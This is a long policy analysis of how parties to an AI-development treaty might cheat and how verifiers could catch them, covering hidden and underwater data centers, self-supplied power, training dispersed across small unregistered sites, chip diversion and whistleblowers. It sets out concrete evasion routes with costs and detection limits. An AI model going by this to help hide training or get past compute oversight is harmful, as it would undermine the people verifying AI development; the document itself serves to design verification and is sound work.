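Wasil and colleagues organize their list differently, pairing each of their ten verification methods with an evasion technique. For example, a cheater might use older chips to evade an analysis of customs records, or evade inspections of AI developers by doing the work in an organization that has not registered as one. This helps people improve a particular method, but a cheater has to evade all the methods in use at once, and a technique that defeats one may make another more effective. Older chips might attract less attention at customs, but they need more electricity for the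 same training run, which makes them easier to find through energy monitoring.

An analyst who follows a single route from the first purchase to the finished model will notice such conflicts. The same exercise also reveals routes that no method covers. A list of methods, such as satellites and customs records, leaves out any danger that nobody has tried to detect. For example, distilling a foreign company's model might require no large data center and no unusual import of chips. Most of the ten methods would then detect little, although a whistleblower or an inspection of the developer might still reveal it.

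MIRI changed its draft as a result of this kind of work. Its researchers had long known about distributed training and had chosen the 25-gigabit limit on connections with it in mind. But they saw the need for a memory limit only after one of them studied distributed training in depth.

### Writing an entry

Each route needs the same information, so that readers can compare a hidden data center with a stolen model.

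| Field | What the analyst records |
|---|---|
| Rule broken | The clause that forbids the activity, or a note that no clause clearly does |
| Resources | The chips, power, buildings, staff, data and existing models required |
| Secret steps | Everything that must stay hidden for the route to work |
| Cost | Total spending, including the extra cost of concealment |
| Time | How long the route takes from the decision to cheat to the finished model |
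| Signatures | The traces each step leaves and who could observe them |
| Detectability | The probability of discovery within a stated time, given stated measures |
| Payoff | The capability gained before discovery, compared with what compliant parties have |
| Confidence | Whether the estimates rest on tests, calculations or judgment |
| Countermeasure | What would close the route, whether it is ready, and whose cooperation it needs |

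Detectability needs particular care, because it depends on what inspectors are allowed to do. Suppose a party declares N chips at a site and secretly removes M of them. If inspectors ask to see n chips chosen at random, the probability that at least one is missing is about

1 − (1 − M/N)^n.

If 1,000 of 100,000 chips are missing, inspectors need to ask to see about 230 to have a 90 percent chance of noticing. If only 100 are missing, they need to ask to see about 2,300. They must also repeat the check, since the party could remove chips the day after an inspection. Baker uses a version of the formula behind these numbers, multiplied by the number of checks per year, to roughly estimate the cost of inspections. He concludes that the direct costs would be lower than those of nuclear inspections or roughly similar, meaning less than ten times as high. But these checks cannot find chips that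 the party never declared, so a 90 percent chance of detection is meaningful only if the entry names both the cheating route and the inspection.

Verifiers can use the list of secret steps to work out who would have to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues expect that faking the software records of a training run would require AI researchers and engineers, while tampering with monitoring built into chips would probably require hardware security experts. One academic they interviewed estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. Verifiers might be able to contact most of them and offer a safe way to report cheating. As with the obstacles to hiding a nuclear test, the steps may not be independent, since one loyal and well-guarded team might keep several of them secret.

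How much a party gains by cheating depends on what the other parties are doing. If compliant parties have stopped improving their models, even a modest advance puts the cheater ahead. If the agreement allows them to train with up to 10^27 FLOP, the cheater may need a much larger run to gain anything, and larger runs are usually easier to detect.

For countermeasures, Koopmanschap and Barten usefully record what each detection method requires. A state can use satellites without anyone's permission, but drones need access to the other country's airspace, and monitoring electricity use needs help from its utilities. A suspected government could refuse both. The entry should also say how often a countermeasure would raise false alarms, because inspectors who keep accusing innocent companies will soon lose support.

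### Asking outsiders what is missing

The people who draw up a catalog may overlook the same things when listing cheating routes as when choosing verification methods. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts in fields such as computer security, hardware and international relations, and asked them to point out errors and omissions. Their standard questions included one about whether they had missed any promising verification methods, but none directly about how a party might cheat. Even after these interviews, they do not claim that their list is complete. It would be better to ask reviewers of a catalog of routes how they would get around the agreement before showing them the planned defenses.

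Wasil and colleagues propose drawing up the list in rounds. A red team thinks of ways to hide a training run or a data center, and a blue team works out how verifiers could catch it. The red team then looks for a way around those measures. Each round could add a route, change an estimate, or show that a route that seemed easy becomes hard once verifiers respond.

Outside review also makes the catalog more useful to cheaters. Scher acknowledges that verification research could help evaders, but he thinks his own paper adds little to that risk and that the benefit of more detailed proposals outweighs it. His argument is stronger for general descriptions of a route and its signatures than for detailed instructions. A government could publish the general descriptions for anyone to criticize and show the detailed instructions only to vetted reviewers, although fewer people would then be checking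 those instructions for mistakes.

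## How large a data center could be hidden?

The most direct way to cheat is to fill a building with AI chips and not declare it. How hard the building is to hide depends mostly on its size. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a large Google data center in Nebraska that, in September 2026, held an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents, had 237 megawatts (MW) of power for its computing equipment and had cost $9 billion. At the same ratios, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 12 MW and $450 million, and one with 100 would need 0.12 MW and $4.5 million.

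### What gives a large site away

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so the more power a data center uses, the more cooling equipment it needs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations as the features that distinguish AI data centers in satellite images. Scher and colleagues add transmission lines, which are visible in public images of aluminum smelters and desalination plants that need similar amounts of power. A party could bury the lines, but the digging would take a long time and would also be visible to satellites. Scher and colleagues think it unlikely that any large data center runs on buried lines today.

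Construction is also hard to hide. Epoch AI uses satellite images to date when the land is cleared, when the buildings are roofed and when the work ends, and low-resolution images are enough for the first two. The largest, gigawatt-scale sites take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). A site a hundredth of that size should take less time to build, but satellites would still pass over it many times during construction.

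Building a data center also leaves records. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a forum post, proposes linking building permits, requests for grid connections, job advertisements and water use, since several weak signs at one place might together expose a site. Most of the databases it suggests belong to US agencies. They might reveal a data center hidden by a private company in the United States, but a government hiding its own would be unlikely to publish the permit.

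Confirming that a particular building is a data center is much easier than finding one that nobody has mentioned. Epoch AI gets many of its leads from public documents and earlier research, then checks them against images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it has located sites housing 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips this way, though it looked only for large, visible sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that some data centers are too obscure to appear in any news story, rumor or database, and that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing. Verifiers would have to assume that a secret site was similarly obscure.

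### Four sizes of site

Koopmanschap and Barten ask at what size each signature stops being distinctive. They assume about a kilowatt per H100-equivalent, so their site with 10,000 draws about 10 MW. It would use cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. The building could be as small as 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do, so a row of tall towers beside such a small building would look odd.

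A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A data center with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter container, with the same type of air-conditioning units that 43 percent of US commercial buildings have. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but those pictures also show only the outside.

A power company would notice a new 10 MW customer but could not tell from the load alone what the customer was doing. A data center draws roughly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, with an average capacity of about 75 MW.

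| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Data centers with at least this much power | Scher and colleagues' target for registering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | Very large cooling plant | No estimate | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 335 to 1,325 | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a hotel's | 1,325 to 30,000 | Day 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 | Day 100 |

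The worldwide counts come from a 2023 survey by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, except for the 1,000 row, where Koopmanschap and Barten inferred a range from the other two. Pilz and Heim warn that their count above 10 MW is probably too low because it misses facilities in China. This gap matters because China and the United States would be the main parties to an agreement. For the smallest sites in the table, anyone searching would also have to distinguish a hidden data center from millions of other businesses that use similar amounts of electricity.

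Scher and colleagues reach similar conclusions in an appendix on finding chips. They rate satellites and aircraft as very useful for international verification at 10,000 H100-equivalents and above, somewhat useful at 1,000, and not useful at 100. They rate electricity monitoring as useful only at 10,000 and above. Their draft treaty gives parties 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, but the appendix allows two years for clusters between 16 and 100. These ratings are judgments, and Koopmanschap and Barten built on the same draft, so the agreement between the two papers is weaker evidence than agreement between independent papers would be.

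Satellites are thus a reasonable way to police the 10^27 FLOP limits, because only a very large site could break them within months. But they are nearly useless for finding the 100 chips that could break the limit Scher and colleagues propose.

### One test behind the 10,000 figure

The idea that satellites reliably find sites down to 10 MW rests on a single experiment. Joshua Clymer (2025) built a classifier to recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center in the sample above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the 0.5 MW sites was a university cluster.

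Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one study can show that detection is possible at 10 MW but cannot establish the smallest site that anyone could find. Intelligence agencies may also do better than public research suggests. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW (roughly 3,200 to 10,000 H100-equivalents), so the classifier's real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Four misses are also limited evidence, because a program that recognized half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time.

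The figure may also be too optimistic. Clymer tested the program on data centers that were already known. To search a country, verifiers would have to run it on every plausible building, and its false alarms would then matter as much as its misses. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, it would produce 1,000 false alarms for every million buildings. Scher and colleagues' draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites) a year in any one country. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat satellites as a first filter and would check the flagged buildings against electricity records, which might show an abnormal load at a building that looked normal from above.

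The limit will also shift as chips improve, because a site's signatures depend on its power use, while the rules count computing. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt increases by a factor of about 1.6 each year. Epoch AI projects that by late 2028 the Omaha site will hold 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW. At that ratio of computing to power, 10 MW would support about 23,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 8,400 at the site's current ratio. To catch a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, verifiers would then have to recognize sites of 4.4 MW.

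### When the owner is trying to hide it

A government trying to deceive verifiers would do more than leave an ordinary data center unreported, which is the case considered so far. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a site were actively concealed, satellites, aircraft and electricity monitoring would each be only partly effective at finding 100,000 H100-equivalents and would fail to find 10,000. They conclude that hidden sites between those sizes can't be ruled out, although 100,000 would be difficult to hide, and that active concealment needs much more study. They offer only a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, based on the number of chips that nobody could trace to an owner even with more effort, which they put at around a million.

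Scher and Thiergart similarly thought in 2024 that a state could probably hide a site with 5,000 AI chips, which would draw about 6 MW, and disguise its cooling fairly easily. They also thought several such sites might work together on one training run. They therefore recommended tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for buildings. Searches would also waste effort, since more than 80 percent of data center power at the time went to work other than AI.

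A data center could evade electricity monitoring by generating its own power. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this relatively straightforward at any scale, and note that US policies encouraging data centers to supply themselves may make private power plants look normal. Scher and Thiergart think a state could secretly set up hundreds of megawatts of generating capacity, though not easily. They mention naval reactors, which produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity each. The US Navy has at least 100 of them.

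A data center that generates its own power stays out of the power company's records but leaves other traces. A gas generator turns perhaps 40 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity, so one that supplied 10 MW would give off another 15 MW as waste heat, more than the chips do. It would also need a steady supply of gas. Verifiers without electricity records could look for the extra heat in infrared images and track gas deliveries.

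### Data centers on the seabed

Seawater would hide a data center from cameras and cool it cheaply. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could carry out a training run on the seabed with 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Existing underwater data centers are sealed pods connected to the shore by power and data cables. Microsoft kept a pod with 864 servers off the Orkney Islands in Scotland from 2018 to 2020. Fewer than 1 percent of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, but Microsoft formally ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander now operates commercial pods off Hainan. All of these pods are tiny compared with a large AI cluster. Microsoft's drew 0.24 MW, while Teague and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 MW.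 Even at 2 MW per pod, more than any independently verified underwater pod has used, the cluster would need 75 to 100 pods spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares.

Cooling an undersea data center would be manageable, and so would powering it, since undersea cables already carry much larger loads. The main difficulty is maintenance. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Technicians on land fix many such problems by hand, for example by unplugging a network connector, cleaning it and plugging it back in. Nobody can do that inside a sealed pod. An operator could install a lot of spare equipment and route around each failure, but Teague and colleagues expect that this would be expensive and seriously delay the training run.

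Once the pods were running, they would be hard to detect. A site that releases heat at a rate P into a current of speed v warms the water by about

P / (c × v × w × d),

where c is the heat needed to warm a cubic meter of water by one degree, w is the width of the site across the current, and d is the depth of water that the heat mixes into. Teague and colleagues assume 200 MW, a width of 100 meters and a mixing depth of 10 meters. A current of only 0.17 meters per second would then keep the warming to 0.3°C, which is within the sea's natural variation, and coastal currents usually flow much faster. In a still lake, 150 MW would warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4°C. Infrared satellites could therefore help to rule out lakes and sheltered inlets but not open coasts.

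Transformers in the pods would hum at 100 or 120 hertz. Teague and colleagues estimate that the whole site would be quieter than a single offshore wind turbine, although their figure could be off by 15 decibels either way. A floating listening device would need to be within about 5 to 20 kilometers to detect the hum, which usually means inside the suspected country's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same hum, so hearing it would prove little. An underwater drone with sonar could map the pods clearly, but an alert host would probably notice it, and verifiers would need the right under the agreement to send one. If a party refused during negotiations to allow such surveys, that would itself look suspicious.

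Verifiers would have a much better chance of finding an undersea data center while it was being built. Large pressure-resistant pods require the same skills as full-sized submarines. Only 14 to 17 countries can build those submarines, and they do so in known shipyards that satellites already watch. About 60 ships lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle heavy power cables. These ships carry transponders that report their position, and radar satellites can detect ships that switch them off. This surveillance would miss a cable laid before the agreement took effect or as part of apparently normal commercial work, but frequent maintenance would probably still bring ships back to the site.

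Teague and colleagues conclude that a hidden data center could be put on the seabed, but that this would be much harder than using an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building. Technicians can easily reach sites on land, deliveries and staff attract little attention there, and construction needs no special ships. Land sites may be easier to find once they are running, but Teague and colleagues think the easier construction outweighs this. Their comparison is a judgment, because they did calculations only for the underwater case.

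### Underground or inside another industry

There is little public evidence on underground data centers. Rock would hide the chips, but the operator would still have to release the heat and, unless the site used an existing mine, truck away the excavated material. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest using seismic sensors to detect vibrations from compressors and fans. The sensors would have to be close to the site, so they could help confirm a suspicion but not search a country, and the operator might be able to dampen the vibrations.

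Webster speculates in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a large military complex in Beijing might conceal an underground AI data center alongside a command center. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that performs at human level across all cognitive tasks.) He says there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, and that a secret program would try to hide any evidence. That is true, but it would be equally true of any large military site with underground space, so it is not a reason to suspect this one in particular. Outsiders could hardly settle the question unless China let inspectors in.

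A party could also hide a data center in an existing factory, which may already have the heavy power lines that would otherwise reveal it. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter to check that nobody has secretly converted one. This is feasible because smelters are few and conspicuous, and anyone who walked into a large data center would recognize it immediately. It would not work for a 1 MW site, which could be in any of thousands of ordinary buildings.

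### The people who would know

Even a well-disguised data center could be exposed by the people who build and run it. Scher and colleagues list AI researchers, data center operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors among those who might reveal an undeclared site. For international verification, they rate whistleblower programs as very useful at every size from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to 16, a rating they give no physical sensor across that whole range. They rate interviews and human intelligence (information from people, including spies) as only somewhat useful, since foreign inspectors could probably do little more than spot checks. A country's own authorities could question people much more freely, but they would be no help if the government itself was cheating.

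The more people know about a hidden data center, the more likely it is that one of them will reveal it. Suppose each has an independent 1 percent chance of doing so in a given year. With 200 such people, the chance that at least one reveals it is 87 percent. With 50 it is 39 percent, and with 20 it is 18 percent. The 1 percent is invented, and real chances are not independent, because a government would choose people it trusted and watch them closely. It could also keep most of the builders from learning what the site was for. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a small site employs fewer people, and the example suggests why whistleblowers would be less likely to expose one.

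Scher and colleagues are hopeful about whistleblowers partly because they expect governments to sign such an agreement only if fear of advanced AI is already widespread. Some people working on a secret project might then share that fear. This seems plausible for technicians with ordinary views, but less so for a team that a government picked for loyalty.

Someone who reports a secret state project risks prison or worse, so the draft treaty provides for protection and asylum. The nuclear inspection system has no such provision. American immigration law has precedents. The CIA Act of 1949 allowed up to 100 defectors a year to settle in the United States with their families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Governments could also pay whistleblowers, though Scher and colleagues warn that other states may see this as paying their citizens to betray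 them.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap but will also flood analysts with disinformation and noise, making well-placed human sources more valuable. Verifiers could have more faked images and records to sort through. The article also points out that security services may use AI to predict where foreign intelligence officers will meet their sources, so those sources may be harder to recruit and protect.

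A tip still has to lead to an inspection. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a country must let inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours of a formal demand. In the meantime, others may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. Twenty-four hours is too little time to remove a substation and a row of cooling towers. But the agreement's Executive Council must approve the demand by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. As worded, the draft apparently lets either of them block an inspection on its own territory. Both would also keep using their own intelligence services, and a veto would probably lead the other side to investigate more closely.

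## Could many small sites together carry out a banned training run?

A party that could not hide one large data center might divide the work among many small ones, an approach called dispersed training. Scher and colleagues propose letting anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without registering them. A site of that size draws about 16 kilowatts, so it would not stand out in satellite images or to power companies. Dispersed training used to be impractical because chips that train a large model together exchange enormous amounts of data, and ordinary internet connections were far too slow.

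### Why training normally needs one cluster

Developers usually give each group of chips its own copy of the model and its own share of the data. After every step, each group calculates how the model's parameters should change. The groups then exchange and average these changes, so that they all start the next step from the same model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that each exchange would take about eight days for a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, at a typical home upload speed of about 60 megabits per second. The run needs about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take some 5,000 years. Data centers avoid this delay because their links are thousands of times faster.

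The sites could communicate less often. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces this idea to federated learning, which trains a model on many people's devices without collecting their data. In a method called local SGD, each copy of the model trains alone for many steps before being averaged with the others. Averaging every hundred steps instead of every step cuts communication to a hundredth, but the copies drift apart between exchanges, which makes averaging less effective.

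In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted this idea to language models as DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. They cut communication by a factor of 500 with a small loss in performance. Later versions send part of the model at a time while the chips keep working, or compress the changes before sending them. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version that also lets the copies of the model run without waiting for each other, so the run can continue if some sites fail.

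### The largest run so far

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes training that one developer spreads over several clusters from training that volunteers carry out together. A cheating government would want the first kind, but most of the public evidence comes from the second.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest publicly known training run over the internet, measured by total computing. The run produced a 72-billion-parameter model, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments), and participants could join and leave as they liked. The model performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data center and released in 2023. *ImportAI 449* (Import AI, 2026) puts the number of participants at about 20 and says people would have enjoyed using the model in 2023 or 2024.

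Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the largest known training run and just under half the 10^24 limit that Scher and colleagues propose. So nobody has publicly shown that dispersed training can violate even the strictest proposed ban on new models. Each participant also had at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, or about 18 H100-equivalents, so the draft treaty would have required every site to be registered. The organizers ran the project in public, so it is evidence that the method works but not that anyone could hide such a run.

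Cruz's *Orion-100B* (2026) reports a larger model, with 100 billion parameters, but his team stopped training after two days and 1.1 billion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 1/700 as much computing as Covenant-72B. *Agora* (2026) describes an 8.6-billion-parameter model that 330 contributors trained in 40 days, mostly on consumer graphics cards. The run was 63 percent as compute-efficient as a centralized one. By the same estimate, it used about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, so a run mostly on consumer hardware can now exceed the 10^22 FLOP threshold above which Scher and colleagues would require approval.

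### What it would cost to pass each threshold

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) asks whether a well-funded developer could train a large model using only sites too small to need registration. He works at MIRI and is testing a proposal by his colleagues. He assumes that every site stays below 16 H100-equivalents, that the sites communicate over ordinary internet connections, that the regulator is looking for them, and that the developer has at most two years.

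The two-year limit comes from a formula for the longest training run worth attempting:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I),

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and investment. When these grow quickly, a developer who starts later with better equipment overtakes one who started early, and at recent growth rates no run should last longer than about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a strict agreement would slow all three, which raises the limit to about 740 days. Scher and colleagues regarded a two-year run as impractical, but their own agreement would make it more worthwhile.

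Rahman's simulator then finds the cheapest way to reach each threshold.

| Target | Sites | Hardware cost | Computing left after all losses | Equivalent run in one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 78% | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 23% | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 8% | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The first target is the ban in the draft treaty. The other two are the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, which impose duties on developers but don't prohibit anything. The costs cover only hardware, so a cheater would also have to pay for electricity, premises, staff and secrecy.

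### Why the cost climbs so steeply

Raising the target from 10^24 to 10^25 multiplies the cost by about 19, and the next tenfold step multiplies it by more than 120. Rahman calculates the useful computing as

operations performed × η × χ,

where η is the fraction that survives dispersion and χ is the fraction that survives training a model of the wrong size.

Infrequent communication wastes only about 2 to 10 percent of the computing, and compression about 1 percent. For most runs, averaging many copies that have learned from different data accounts for the largest part of η. Rahman compares this to descending two parallel valleys, where the point halfway between them may be on top of the hill. In his simulations, averaging alone wastes between 10 and 85 percent of the computing, and the loss grows with the number of copies.

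The other factor, χ, reflects the limited memory at each small site. For a given amount of computing, one balance between model size and training data is most efficient. A cheater whose sites can hold only a small model has to keep training it well past the point where a larger model would have learned more from the same computing. In the 10^26 run, the model gets about 51 times the efficient amount of data. A cheater could instead split one model across several sites, but the sites would then have to exchange intermediate results constantly, and compressing those results causes another loss.

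The FLOP totals therefore overstate what the cheater gains. Between the second and third rows of the table, the cost rises more than 120-fold but the useful computing only about threefold. The $3.8 billion run equals an efficient run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, a model from 2023. Better algorithms would make the new model stronger than GPT-4, but that is still a poor return on the money. Rahman warns that his measure is too harsh on mildly overtrained models, because developers often train small models for longer to make them cheaper to run. This caveat is fair for a run with a few times the efficient amount of data, but it hardly applies to a run with 51 times that amount.

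### How reliable are the estimates?

Nobody has carried out any of these runs. Rahman fitted the main efficiency losses to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated to up to 250 times as many copies. The 10^24 estimate involves only two sites and about twice the computing of Covenant-72B, so it is close to what people have already done. The 10^26 estimate is much more speculative. Rahman says that with more cautious assumptions about splitting models across sites, the useful computing from 2,000 sites could be about half his best guess.

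Covenant-72B is a partial check on Rahman's simulator, because it was released after he first built it. Its developers compressed their updates about nine times as much as he had assumed, with negligible loss, and he changed the simulator's compression setting to match. Epoch AI calculates that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as one cluster for the same performance, which is in the same range as Rahman's larger losses. But both estimates extrapolate from the same 2025 study of DiLoCo, so their agreement is weak evidence.

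Some of the assumptions favor the cheater. The largest runs would need tens of trillions of tokens of good, unrepeated data, more than open-web collections have so far provided. The cheapest setup for each threshold only just reaches it in two years, so reaching it in six months would take at least four times the hardware. Rahman says his setups would still exceed the thresholds by wide margins if the cheater had only six months, which is true of the larger setups measured against the lower thresholds but not of the cheapest ones.

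Better training methods would also help the cheater. *SPICE* (2026) presents a method that limits the loss in quality as the number of copies grows. That loss is the main reason for the high costs in Rahman's model. Article VIII of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would restrict research on dispersed training because it could help cheaters. The restriction might slow further progress, but methods already published would remain available.

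### Registering memory as well as speed

Rahman's main legal proposal is a limit on unregistered memory, which MIRI has since added to its draft treaty. He estimates that this cuts the largest model that fits at one unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A cheater must then either overtrain a smaller model or split a larger one across sites. He also estimates that the rule raises the cost of a 10^25 run by roughly 50 percent, less than the near doubling that MIRI reports. Research workstations, standard eight-chip servers and rendering farms would mostly stay below the limit, so few innocent owners would have to register.

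The memory limit does not prevent the cheapest breach in Rahman's results, because the two sites that pass 10^24 FLOP already comply with it. The sites in the 10^26 FLOP run also comply, so the limit makes a difference mainly for runs between these sizes.

### Finding the network

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against private groups and against states. The ratings are his judgments, not outputs of the simulator.

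| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

He recommends the first four. Capping internet speeds would burden everyone, and a site's traffic would be encrypted and no heavier than an ordinary household's.

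A chip registry works well against dispersed training because dispersing a run wastes computing and so requires more chips. Rahman estimates that a 10^25 run spread across sites connected at 100 megabits per second costs about three times as much as the same run in one cluster. But the registry has to include existing chips, because even the 10^26 run would need only about 75,000 H100-equivalents, less than 2 percent of the 4.5 million whose owners Epoch AI has not traced.

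Future chips could also restrict which other chips they communicate with. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests building chips into fixed groups with fast links inside and severely limited links to the outside. Rahman thinks this would block dispersed training. It would work only if the outside limit were extremely low, because DiLoCo is designed to need thousands of times less communication.

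Investigators can also trace spending. A private company that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI hardware in small batches would leave records, and forensic accountants already look for a similar pattern when people split bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. But a purchase of $1.6 million would attract much less attention, and a government could hide far larger sums in its budget.

Baker and colleagues concede that a network of thousands of consumer devices would undermine verification methods that monitor AI chips, but argue that it would probably need many accomplices, so whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies could still expose it. This argument is stronger for larger runs, which would need more staff. The two sites of the 10^24 run might need no more staff than a small office. At the failure rate that Meta recorded while training Llama 3, the 34 sites of the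 10^25 run would have about 95 failures a year, which a few trusted technicians could handle, while the 4,706 sites of the 10^26 run would have about 13,000.

A training run split across many sites still needs people to design the model, and some of them might report it. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 529 to Llama 3, though they expect automation to reduce such numbers. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as weak against states because insiders abroad are hard to reach and protect. His colleagues Scher and others rated them very useful for finding even the smallest clusters. Rahman's view seems more plausible for a network of a few dozen sites run by a security service.

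Inspectors who find one site may find evidence there that leads to the others. Rahman advises them to visit all the suspected sites at the same time, because a run that uses the newest training methods can continue after losing some of its sites. The draft treaty's 20 inspections a year per country would not cover the 34 sites of the 10^25 run.

### What is left of cluster thresholds

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption that frontier training happens in large, identifiable clusters "increasingly fragile". It also cites Mueller's stronger claim that AI computing is just distributed computing, and that governing it would require unrealistic control over all distributed computing infrastructure. Rahman's figures do not support Mueller's claim. Splitting a 10^26 FLOP run across unregistered sites would be extremely expensive and inefficient if each site had to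 stay below 16 H100-equivalents.

The same rule does little to protect a training limit of 10^24 FLOP, which two small sites could break together. It does even less to protect the draft's lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model, because a single unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would reach that limit in about 73 days.

Agreements with higher training limits also tend to leave larger clusters unmonitored. *A Narrow Path*, for example, requires licenses only for clusters above about 100 H100s. Reaching its 10^27 FLOP limit in two years would take about 16,000 H100s, which could be split among 160 unlicensed sites, not counting any efficiency lost by dispersing the run. Larger sites can hold larger models, and Rahman finds that costs rise much more slowly when a cheater can use them. Negotiators therefore need to set the training limit and the cluster threshold together,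 and verifiers need to know how many chips a party has across all its sites.

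## Could chips be diverted or made in secret?

To find out how many chips a party has, verifiers could keep accounts, as a warehouse does. The number of chips that should be present today is

opening stock + chips made or imported − chips exported − chips scrapped.

The number of chips a party should have is its opening stock plus production, minus exports and scrapped chips. If inspectors find fewer, someone has probably diverted the rest. To hide the diversion, a cheater has to falsify one of these figures by leaving chips out of the opening stock, hiding production, exporting to a false buyer, or recording chips as scrapped when they weren't.

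A new chip passes through many hands before anyone installs it. One factory makes the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and a packaging plant joins them to their memory. Another company builds the servers, and distributors and shippers take them to the buyer. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies 11 tactics that smugglers might use between the first purchase and the final border crossing. CSIS believes smuggling is probably more common than people suspect, partly because they underestimate the range of tactics.

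### Chips that exist before the agreement

A party could most easily falsify the opening stock, because no complete record exists to compare it with. Epoch AI has not traced 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to a particular company. Of these, 1.12 million are in China, and 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten base their rough ceiling of a million hidden chips on the expectation that researchers could trace much of the 4.5 million.

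The chips in these figures appear to be H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies the same total of about 20 million. Epoch AI converts other chips by comparing their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with the H100's, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. A million missing H100-equivalents could therefore be as few as 430,000 TPUv7 chips.

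The true number could also be well above a million. Epoch AI divides estimated sales among the large owners, using financial disclosures, company statements and analysts' research, and assigns the rest to "Other". Its confidence interval for the chips Google designs itself runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. That 1.4 million range, for one well-known owner, is larger than the whole supposed ceiling. Estimates for China vary even more. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes independent supply-based and demand-based estimates that both came to about 2.8 million. That is far above the 1.12 million in Epoch AI's remainder, though different dates and methods may explain part of the gap. ChinaTalk is confident in its figure only to within an order of magnitude.

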